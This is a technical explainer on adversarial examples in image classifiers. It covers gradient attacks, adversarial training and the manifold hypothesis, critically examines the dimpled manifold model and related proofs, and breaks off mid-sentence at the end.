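# The dimpled manifold model of adversarial examples, and why some adversarial perturbations look like noise and others like objects

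## Adversarial perturbations, gradient attacks and the surface of natural images

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "aeroplane". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Two teams, whose first authors were Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, reported the effect independently in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains what became the usual illustration. It shows a photograph of a panda, a faint pattern, and the sum of the two, which still looks like the same panda but which the network GoogLeNet puts in a different class. Magnified, the pattern looks like television static.

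Other perturbations are easy to recognise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) applied the same attack, with the same size limit, to ordinary networks and to robust models, which had been trained to resist small perturbations. The attack produced noisy versions of the starting image when used on ordinary networks, but on robust models it produced features of another class, and the results could often pass for pictures of that class. The size limit was far larger than that of any perturbation used to train the robust models, so the changes were visible in every case. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe the same contrast for attacks that raise the score of one chosen class.

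*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. It suggests that a trained classifier's boundary between classes lies almost flat against the thin surface that natural images occupy, so the shortest way across the boundary leads off that surface. Most of the definitions needed to judge this proposal come from work done between 2014 and 2018.

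### Images as points

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A 32 by 32 pixel image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark has 3,072 numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common input size for the ImageNet photograph collection, has 150,528, and a greyscale handwritten digit from MNIST has 784. Each list is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the length of the list, and all possible images of one size fill a cube with sides of length 1.

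Opposite corners of this cube lie $\sqrt{n}$ apart, which is about 388 for the larger images. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130. Shamir and colleagues limited perturbations in their main ImageNet attack to a length of at most 2.

A classifier scores every class and reports the one with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal and higher than all others. This equality is one equation in $n$ unknowns, so the boundary normally has $n-1$ dimensions, like a curve that divides a plane or a sheet that divides a room.

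The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a poor answer for the image $x$ with correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to make the loss large. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ consists of $n$ slopes, one for each number in the image, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

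The same calculation works for $f(x)$, the score of the correct class minus the score of its nearest rival, which is zero on the boundary. As long as $f$ is close to linear near $x$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is roughly

$$\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2}.$$

A classifier can be very confident about an image that is very close to the decision boundary if $f$ is steep enough there. At the boundary, the gradient of $f$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so the direction of a gradient attack gives information about the boundary's orientation.

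### Attacks that follow the gradient

Whether a perturbation $\delta$ counts as "small" depends on how its size is measured, and two norms are common. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single number. Perturbations with the same L∞ norm can have very different L2 norms. Changing every number of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255, one step of the usual 8-bit scale, gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing only one number by 1/255 gives the same L∞ norm but an L2 norm of 0.004. Neither norm tracks human perception closely, and *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) makes this point against relying on L∞ alone.

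Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A small perturbation then changes the loss by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope for the $i$-th number. If each $\delta_i$ can be anything between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the loss increases most when every number moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its slope. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. This is the gradient rescaled, so it keeps the relative sizes of the slopes, which the sign step discards.

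A single gradient step is often enough to fool a classifier. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, so that thousands of tiny changes, all pushing the output the same way, add up to a large change. Tanay and Griffin objected that a linear model's ordinary output also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the ordinary output stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were as visible as before.

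Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. In the L∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image whenever the accumulated change exceeds $\epsilon$. The L2 form replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "guacamole" for a cat, an attacker decreases the loss for that target instead of increasing the loss for the true label.

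Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses hardly varied. They argued that an attack with access only to gradients is unlikely to do much better. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Many different directions around a single image therefore fool the network about equally well.

### Adversarial training

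The same paper gives the usual formulation of the defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it. The outer minimisation is normal training on the images the attack just produced, with their correct labels. Each update changes the parameters, so the attack has to be run again for the next one.

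An early form of adversarial training, which used FGSM, cut the error rate of one of Goodfellow's MNIST networks on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Adversarial training needs larger networks and more computing time, and Tsipras and colleagues found that with a full training set it also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

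A claim that a model is robust always refers to perturbations of some size in some norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, cite a test where an MNIST model trained to resist L∞ attacks fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks. They also prove, for data on two concentric spheres, that the most robust decision boundary in one of these norms is not the most robust in the other.

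### The manifold hypothesis

An image whose 150,528 numbers are all chosen at random will almost certainly look like static, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, whose dimension $k$ is much smaller than $n$. For example, each picture in a well-known set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face has 4,096 pixels, but the pictures differ only in the position of the camera, which takes two numbers to describe, and the lighting, which takes one. The pictures should therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

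Nobody knows $k$ for ordinary photographs, and the estimates disagree. Some methods estimate $k$ from the spacing of nearest neighbours, since the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ on a $k$-dimensional surface grows like $r^k$. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used such a method to put ImageNet between 26 and 43 dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work suggesting that this range is far too low. It also cites estimates from diffusion models, a kind of image generator, of 66 dimensions for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

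*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods. Their estimates range from about 8 to 85 for the digit 1 and from 3.5 to 26 for the sculpted face. All these values are below the number of pixels, though an estimate of 152 for 784-pixel images is still about a fifth of the pixel count.

Natural images may not lie on a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports different dimensions for different classes, which fits a collection of surfaces better than a single one. In November 2026, *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), which relies on the hypothesis for small image patches, still described low dimension as "an empirical and conjectural premise".

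If the hypothesis holds at least roughly, every perturbation of a natural image splits into two parts. At any point of a smooth surface there are $k$ independent tangent directions, along which a short step stays on the surface to a good approximation. The other $n-k$ directions are perpendicular to it, and their number is the surface's codimension. Turning the lamp in the face pictures is a step along the surface, or on-manifold. Darkening one isolated pixel on the cheek is very nearly off-manifold, since no camera position or lighting produces it. The two parts meet at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole:

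$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|\delta_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \|\delta_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

### Why a random direction is almost perpendicular

If $\delta$ points in a random direction unrelated to images, its on-manifold part accounts on average for a share $k/n$ of its squared length. This is because we can rotate the coordinates so that the $k$ tangent directions become the first $k$ axes. All axes are equivalent for a random direction, so each of the $n$ squared coordinates has the same expected share, $1/n$, and the first $k$ together have $k/n$. When $k$ is large, the share stays close to this average, a standard result that appears in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) as the random projection theorem. The on-manifold part is therefore about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times as long as $\delta$.

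Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into $k$ numbers and then rebuild it. Their choices of $k$ give the following values for a random direction.

| Data set | $n$ | $k$ | On-manifold share of squared length | Angle to the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1/49 | about 82° |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1/24 | about 78° |
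| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1/42 | about 81° |

With Pope's upper figure of 43 dimensions for ImageNet the angle would be 89 degrees.

An angle of 80 degrees between an adversarial perturbation and the image manifold does not by itself support an off-manifold explanation, because plain noise makes about the same angle. Noise of the same size as the perturbation seldom changes a classifier's answer, so pointing away from the manifold cannot be what makes a perturbation adversarial. A measured angle counts as evidence only when it differs from the angle expected by chance.

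### Geometric accounts before 2021

Tanay and Griffin were among the first to propose that the boundary lies close to the data. In their account, it separates two classes properly within the surface of the data but tilts outside it. They showed that such tilting barely changes how linear classifiers label the data. If the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction reclassifies only 0.2% of the points but greatly shortens the distance an attacker has to cover.

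In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) instead found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself. They trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a typical point. They also proved that in $n$ dimensions, any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of the inner sphere has errors within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of most points on it. But each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so each point has only one direction perpendicular to the sphere, whereas under the manifold hypothesis a photograph has many directions perpendicular to the image manifold.

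Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain adversarial examples mainly by high codimension, the large number of directions perpendicular to the image manifold. To resist every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has $n$ dimensions, while the manifold has only $k$. A classifier can therefore label every natural image correctly even though its decision boundary cuts through the tube, and each additional perpendicular direction is another in which this can happen.

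Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found adversarial examples both off and on the data manifold. Ordinary attacks on their networks left the manifold at nearly a right angle and looked like noise. Attacks confined to an approximate manifold, built with a generative model, also succeeded, but made meaningful changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten "8". Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, the same mistakes that show up on a test set.

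Shamir and colleagues cite all four papers and accept that earlier authors had described the boundary as close to the images. They add an account of how training brings it there.

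## What the dimpled manifold model claims

### Two pictures of a trained classifier

Shamir and colleagues reject the usual drawing of a classifier when the data are images, because it does not fit adversarial examples. The drawing shows two clusters of points, such as cats and guacamole, with the decision boundary in the empty space midway between them. To cross that boundary, a cat picture would have to move about half the distance to the guacamole, and it should then look a good deal like guacamole. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so the distance to the boundary would be about 65. Successful attacks move the picture less than 2, and the result still looks like a cat.

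The picture that the dimpled manifold model rejects is still in use. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) defines a perfect classifier as one whose boundary lies exactly between the surfaces of two classes, and attributes adversarial examples to the gap between this ideal and the boundary that a network learns. This definition describes where the boundary should be, whereas Shamir and colleagues address where training puts it.

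Shamir and colleagues picture the space of all images as a three-dimensional cube, with the natural images forming a gently curved two-dimensional sheet inside it. The training examples of two classes are red and blue points scattered over the sheet. The decision boundary is also a two-dimensional surface. It could stand on the sheet like a wall, following the border between red and blue regions. It could also lie along the sheet, almost touching it everywhere, with slight bends, called dimples, that take it just below the red points and just above the blue ones. Both surfaces classify every training example correctly, and Shamir and colleagues claim that training produces the dimpled one.

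A classifier with a dimpled boundary labels nearly everything above the sheet "red" and nearly everything below it "blue", although almost none of those points are natural images. The dimpled manifold model also puts both classes on a single sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead gave each class its own surface, which changes which directions count as off-manifold.

### Clinging, dimpling and steep slopes

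The model makes two testable claims about real networks. The first is that training has two phases. In the usually fast clinging phase, the decision boundary starts at a random orientation and moves very close to the image manifold. In the usually slow dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bulges that put it on the correct side of each training example. The second claim is that a trained network has large gradients perpendicular to the manifold.

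A small formula connects the two. Let $u$ be a position on the sheet, $v$ the height above it, and $h(u)$ the height of the boundary at that position. The simplest score with this boundary is

$$f(u,v) = s\,\big(v - h(u)\big),$$

where a positive score means red and $s$ is the steepness across the sheet. A natural image has $v = 0$, so its score is $-s\,h(u)$. Suppose the dimples are 0.1 deep and the network gives its training examples a score of 10 in the right direction, which the usual conversion to probabilities turns into 99.995% confidence. Then $s$ must be 100. Confident answers and shallow dimples together require a steep slope.

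The direction follows from the same formula. The gradient of $f$ has a part of size $s$ across the sheet and a part of size $s\,|\nabla h|$ along it, so the share of its squared length that lies on the manifold is

$$\frac{|\nabla h|^2}{1+|\nabla h|^2}.$$

For instance, a red and a blue example might lie 5 units apart on the sheet, with the boundary following a smooth wave that passes 0.1 above the sheet at one and 0.1 below it at the other. The wave's slope is zero at both examples, so the gradient there is exactly perpendicular to the sheet. The wave is steepest halfway between them, where its slope is about 0.06 and the gradient is less than 4 degrees from perpendicular. An attacker starting at the red example can reach the boundary by moving 0.1 perpendicular to the sheet or 2.5 along it.

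The abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2021, offers explanations of why adversarial examples exist, why they are so close to the original images, why they look like noise, and why training on mislabelled adversarial images can still work. It highlights experimental support for one claim, that the perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. The revised abstract opens with the clinging and dimpling phases of training, which the first abstract doesn't mention. It also adds a comparison of on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations and the claim that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

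The revised abstract also says that perturbations look like noise "rather than like the target class", but a perturbation can look like neither. One example is a faint halo around a cat when the target class is guacamole.

### The argument from training

Shamir and colleagues explain why training would produce this shape by comparing its updates to hammer blows on the boundary. A new network has random parameters, so its boundary starts with a random orientation. When a red example lies on the blue side, each gradient step raises its score for red, which moves the nearby part of the boundary towards the example and eventually past it. A misclassified blue example moves the boundary the other way. This much follows from how gradient descent works, provided the steps are small.

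The conclusion that the boundary ends up flat against the sheet assumes that red and blue points alternate all over the sheet. If they do, they push the boundary from both sides everywhere, and a boundary close to the sheet separates them with the least bending. If all the red points lie in one half of the sheet and all the blue points in the other, a single straight wall separates them, and the argument gives no reason for that wall to flatten against the sheet. The cube example doesn't show whether real photographs of cats and aeroplanes alternate in this way.

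The argument also assumes that networks find many gentle dimples easier to learn than one wall with a complicated outline. That is plausible, since the blows become weak once every example is on its correct side, but the training data cannot be the reason. Consider a classifier with the score

$$f_{\text{wall}}(u,v) = -s\,h(u)$$

at every height. Its boundary is a set of vertical walls that meet the sheet exactly where the dimpled boundary crosses it. On the sheet, where $v = 0$, the two classifiers give the same score to every image. They therefore have the same training loss, the same test accuracy and the same confidence, and differ only on images that are not natural. A preference for dimples has to come from somewhere else: the random starting point, the network's architecture, or the route that gradient descent takes.

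The curvature of the sheet might help, because a direction that is perpendicular to the sheet at one image is partly tangent to it at another. An update made for one image can therefore change the slope along the sheet elsewhere. A flat sheet has no such effect, so comparing flat and curved artificial data can directly test this part of the argument.

### Why adversarial examples exist and why they are close

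Under the model, adversarial examples exist because every natural image lies just across a decision boundary from another class. They are close to the original images because the dimples are shallow. In agreement with this, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found the boundary close to test images across large subspaces rather than in a few isolated directions.

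A short distance to the boundary is weaker evidence for clinging than it seems. Even without training, a flat boundary with a random orientation that passes through the average ImageNet picture would be close to most pictures. If two pictures are typically 130 apart, each is about $130/\sqrt{2} \approx 92$ from the average. Its distance to the boundary is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that length, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$. This gives a distance of about $92/388$, or 0.24, which is well within reach of an attack limited to a length of 2.

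Such a boundary would be useless for classification, but the calculation shows that a boundary with $n-1$ dimensions can easily pass close to most images, unless its orientation follows the main differences between them. The evidence for clinging must therefore be that the boundary moves closer to the images during training.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain why adversarial examples exist and lie close to natural images without assuming that the decision boundary clings to the image manifold. They started from images of uniform noise, changed each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared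 with about 10 for natural images of one class by the same measure. They argue that a region that extends in so many dimensions must be close to every image.

This count does not favor either account, because the dimpled picture also gives each class a region about half the size of the cube. The starting noise probably also inflates the count. The search stopped as soon as the network was confident, and standard networks needed only small changes, so the final images kept most of that noise.

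Salvatore and colleagues also measured how close natural images and uniform noise are to the region that a network classifies as "truck", which bears more directly on clinging. Across networks, natural images of other classes were only slightly closer to that region than the noise was. If a network's class regions are about as close to noise as to photographs, a process that draws the boundary towards the image manifold is hardly needed to explain why they are close to photographs. They also conclude that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

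### Why robustness would cost accuracy

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to its limits on slope. A network with shallow dimples relies on a steep slope perpendicular to the image sheet to give confident answers. A defence that limits the slope in every direction prevents this, making the network harder to train and therefore less accurate.

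In the example with a red and a blue point 5 apart, a network that resists every perturbation up to a length of 2 needs a boundary at least 2 away from both points. If the boundary still runs along the sheet, it has to swing from 2 below the sheet to 2 above it over a distance of 5, whereas an ordinary network's boundary swings only from 0.1 below to 0.1 above. The larger swings make the boundary much harder to fit when there are many examples of mixed colours.

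The geometry alone does not force a loss of accuracy. An upright wall halfway between the two points is 2.5 from each, so a classifier with that wall would resist perturbations of length 2 and still label both points correctly. The explanation works only if walls are harder for networks to learn than dimples, and the argument from training depends on the same assumption.

### Why the perturbations would look like noise

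The shortest way from a cat picture to a dimpled boundary leads straight off the sheet of natural images. Guacamole pictures lie elsewhere on the sheet, so under this model there is no reason to expect the perturbation to resemble them. Shamir and colleagues also argue that the perturbation would look like static because it consists of thousands of tiny changes. A vector of length 1 that is spread over all $n$ numbers of an image has entries of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image this is 0.0026, less than one step of the 8-bit scale.

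The size of the entries explains why the perturbation is faint, but not why it would look random. Adding the same amount to every number in the image, for a total change of length 1, makes each entry of the change exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$ and brightens the image uniformly. A photograph of guacamole scaled down to length 1 also has entries of about this size.

A perturbation perpendicular to the manifold can still resemble the target class. On a circle, the direction from any point to the opposite point is perpendicular to the circle at the starting point, yet it leads to another point on the circle. The image manifold is also curved, so the direction from a cat image to a particular guacamole image may be largely perpendicular to the manifold at the cat image.

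A pair of image classes constructed by Tanay and Griffin shows that an off-manifold perturbation can be simple, visible and characteristic of the target class. The left half of every 100 by 100 image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half, so its gradient perturbation uniformly brightened or darkened the right half. Images of the black class differ from one another only in the left half, so this perturbation is exactly perpendicular to the surface of that class. It would count as on-manifold only if the surface also included the grey images in between, which belong to neither class. Tanay and Griffin used the example for a different purpose, to show that linear classifiers need not have adversarial examples.

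A deeper problem is that the cube has too few dimensions. A sheet in a cube has only one line perpendicular to it at each point. Shamir and colleagues chose 128 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 manifold, which leaves 2,944 independent directions perpendicular to it at each image, so being perpendicular to the manifold does not determine a single direction in image space.

The decision boundary, however, has only one perpendicular direction at each point, because it has one dimension fewer than the whole space. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) states that this holds with probability 1 for two-class networks built from smooth functions and trained from random initial weights. So even if the boundary lies flat against the manifold, its perpendicular can be any direction in a 2,944-dimensional space.

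Most directions perpendicular to the manifold look like static, because their entries are unrelated to one another. But some may look like outlines, grids or smooth washes of colour. The model therefore implies that a perturbation will look like noise only if we also assume that the direction a network ends up with is effectively random among those perpendicular to the manifold.

### Is the direction random?

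The assumption is false if it means that any perpendicular direction would serve the attacker equally well. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one. Their proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose boundary curves only slightly. For CIFAR-10 the factor is about 55. If the attacker chooses at random among the 2,944 perpendicular directions, the factor falls only to about 54, even if the boundary lies perfectly flat against the manifold.

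The other possible meaning is that each network has a specific direction at each image, but that this direction has the statistics of noise, perhaps because it is left over from the network's random starting weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, give evidence against a simple form of this idea. They looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's answer on most images. If the boundary's orientation near one image were unrelated to its orientation near another, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as random noise that fools the network, which they estimated at about 20,000 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Perturbations of length 2,000 changed the answers of six networks on 82% to 90% of new images.

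They then computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for many images, which gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary near each one. These directions lay largely in a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 taken from the subspace's 100 main directions fooled the network CaffeNet on nearly 38% of other images, while an unrestricted random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%. The directions at different images are therefore related, but they need not have visible structure, since a network could in principle reuse the same few patterns of static everywhere.

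Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by processing the same images in different orders. Any two of the five were at least 84 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular, yet all five showed a similar visible pattern. We therefore cannot determine what a perturbation looks like by measuring angles.

Perturbations made for one network also work on others. A universal perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than half of the images. If each network had its own random direction within the perpendicular space, a perturbation made for one would act on the others like ordinary noise. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer the main remaining mystery and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it. A common shape would restrict all networks to the same perpendicular space, but that space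 still has thousands of dimensions, so something else must bring the networks to similar directions within it.

Even the observation being explained, that adversarial perturbations look like noise, holds only for some attacks. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the well-known perturbation for GoogLeNet is mostly fine detail that nobody can interpret, while the perturbation for a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. Shamir and colleagues themselves note in an appendix that L2 perturbations look much less random than L∞ ones.

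### What the model predicts

The claim about direction can be tested without relying on anyone's impression of an image. If the boundary clings to the manifold, the on-manifold share of a perturbation must be smaller than the $k/n$ expected of a random direction. Attacks restricted to the manifold must also need much longer perturbations than unrestricted ones, but some increase is expected by chance. Fawzi and colleagues proved that restricting an attack to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions makes the shortest successful perturbation about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long. With the manifold dimensions that Shamir and colleagues used, a boundary oriented independently of the manifold would give roughly the following lengths, relative to an unrestricted attack.

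| Data set | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.02 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.01 | 6.5 |

An on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 that requires a perturbation five times the usual length is therefore not evidence of dimples. To support the dimpled manifold model, the values must be clearly above those in the last column.

The geometry alone predicts little about how a perturbation looks. The perturbation should contain almost none of the changes that would produce a slightly different natural image, such as a turn of the head or a shift in the light. If the attacker has to stay on the manifold, the changes should be larger and make sense to a person. The geometry does not determine what the off-manifold part looks like.

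Adding the assumption of randomness makes the predictions much stricter. The changes should be no larger on the object than on the background, neighbouring pixels should change independently, and perturbations for different images or networks should have nothing in common. The choice of norm should also hardly affect how perturbations look, because keeping only the signs of a random pattern gives another random pattern.

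The model allows for visible structure in one case, when the dimples are deep compared with the distance between examples. Their sides are then steep, and the gradient there tilts towards the sheet. In the example with two points 5 apart, raising the height of the wave from 0.1 to 2 increases the on-manifold share of the gradient halfway between them from 0.4% to 61%. Shamir and colleagues hold that adversarial training deepens the dimples. If so, perturbations against robust models should have a larger on-manifold part and could look more like real objects. Against an ordinary network with shallow dimples, a perturbation that follows the outline of the object could still be perpendicular to the manifold, but its direction would not be random.

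## Toy experiments and proofs on simple data

When the input has only two or three dimensions, one can draw the decision boundary and see whether it stays close to the data. Shamir and colleagues did this for points on a line in a square and for points on a flat sheet in a cube. Melamed and two other researchers later proved that small networks trained on flat data have a large gradient perpendicular to the data. In the proof, however, this gradient comes from the network's random starting weights, and training never changes them in the perpendicular directions.

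### Training on a line and on a sheet

Shamir and colleagues used the same small network for both data sets. Each of its 4,000 hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The network then outputs a weighted sum of these values, using random weights that stay fixed during training. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01, which shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step.

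In both runs the boundary moved very close to the data within a few epochs and then bent gently to fit the labels. When the red and blue points formed a chessboard pattern on a sheet, the final boundary followed the whole sheet, with only shallow dimples. The input gradients at the training points ended up almost perpendicular to the data. Chance cannot explain this, because a random direction in three dimensions has on average two thirds of its squared length along the sheet.

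The data were flat, so a network can produce dimples even without curvature. But a chessboard is the pattern that best suits the dimpled manifold model, and whether the boundary clings to the data depends on how the classes are arranged. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, compared data whose classes overlap along the manifold with data whose classes do not. Without overlap, the network quickly learned a boundary that depended only on position along the manifold, like the upright wall of the previous section. With overlap, the boundary started close to the data and kept changing long after the network had reached 100% accuracy.

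Shamir and colleagues also trained two networks from the same starting weights, one normally and one on adversarial examples from a single-step L2 attack. Adversarial training produced deeper dimples, as the dimpled manifold model predicts.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that lie exactly in a flat subspace $P$ through the origin. Their network has the score

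$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\max(w_i^\top x,\, 0),$$

where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The vector $w_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and each entry starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The output weight $u_i$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random and stays fixed. The theorems use the following symbols, and $k$ no longer stands for the dimension of the manifold.

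| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the CIFAR-10 example |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | input dimensions, called $n$ in earlier sections | 3,072 |
| $\ell$ | directions perpendicular to $P$ | 2,856 |
| $m$ | hidden neurons | any number |
| $k$ | hidden neurons active at the image $x_0$, meaning that $w_i^\top x_0$ is not negative | $m/2$ |

The argument begins with a single training step. For an image $x$ with label $y$, which is 1 or −1, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights of each active neuron by

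$$\Delta w_i = \frac{\eta\, y\, u_i}{1+e^{\,yN(x)}}\; x.$$

This change is a multiple of the image $x$, which lies in $P$, so the change has no part perpendicular to $P$. The perpendicular part of every $w_i$ therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, its value there is always 0 and the weights attached to it never change. These weights have no effect on the training images, but they affect the score once an attacker brightens the pixel.

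The gradient of the score at $x_0$ is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons. Its perpendicular part is therefore a sum of $k$ random vectors, each with $\ell$ independent entries of variance $1/(md)$. Which neurons are active depends only on the parts of the weights inside $P$, so selecting them doesn't make the perpendicular parts any less random. The expected squared length of the sum is $k\ell/(md)$, and in many dimensions the actual value rarely falls below half of this. Theorem 4.1 states the result:

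$$\big\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\nabla N(x_0)\big\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}},$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the starting weights. Here $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps only the part of a vector that is perpendicular to $P$.

To check that real data are roughly flat, Melamed and colleagues computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 216 hold 95% of the variance. If we treat the other 2,856 directions as perpendicular to the data and assume that half the neurons are active, the bound is

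$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2{,}856}{3{,}072}} \approx 0.48.$$

The typical value is about 0.68. The result depends little on how thin the data are, since the bound would still be 0.35 if only half of all directions were perpendicular.

A slope of 0.68 is too shallow to explain real adversarial examples. A score of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence, and at this slope an attacker would have to move about 7 units to bring it to zero. Shamir and colleagues limited their main CIFAR-10 attack to a length of 0.5, and bringing the same score to zero within that length would require an average slope of at least 10. The comparison is rough because their classifier was a deeper network, but the theorem explains the existence of a slope perpendicular to the data much better than its steepness.

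### One perturbation for many inputs

A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby adversarial example, because neurons switch on and off as the input changes and the gradient changes with them. For Theorem 5.1, Melamed and colleagues therefore chose a direction other than the gradient. Let $\hat w_i$ be the perpendicular part of $w_i$, and let $I_+$ and $I_-$ be the sets of neurons with positive and negative output weights. If $x_0$ has a positive score, the perturbation is

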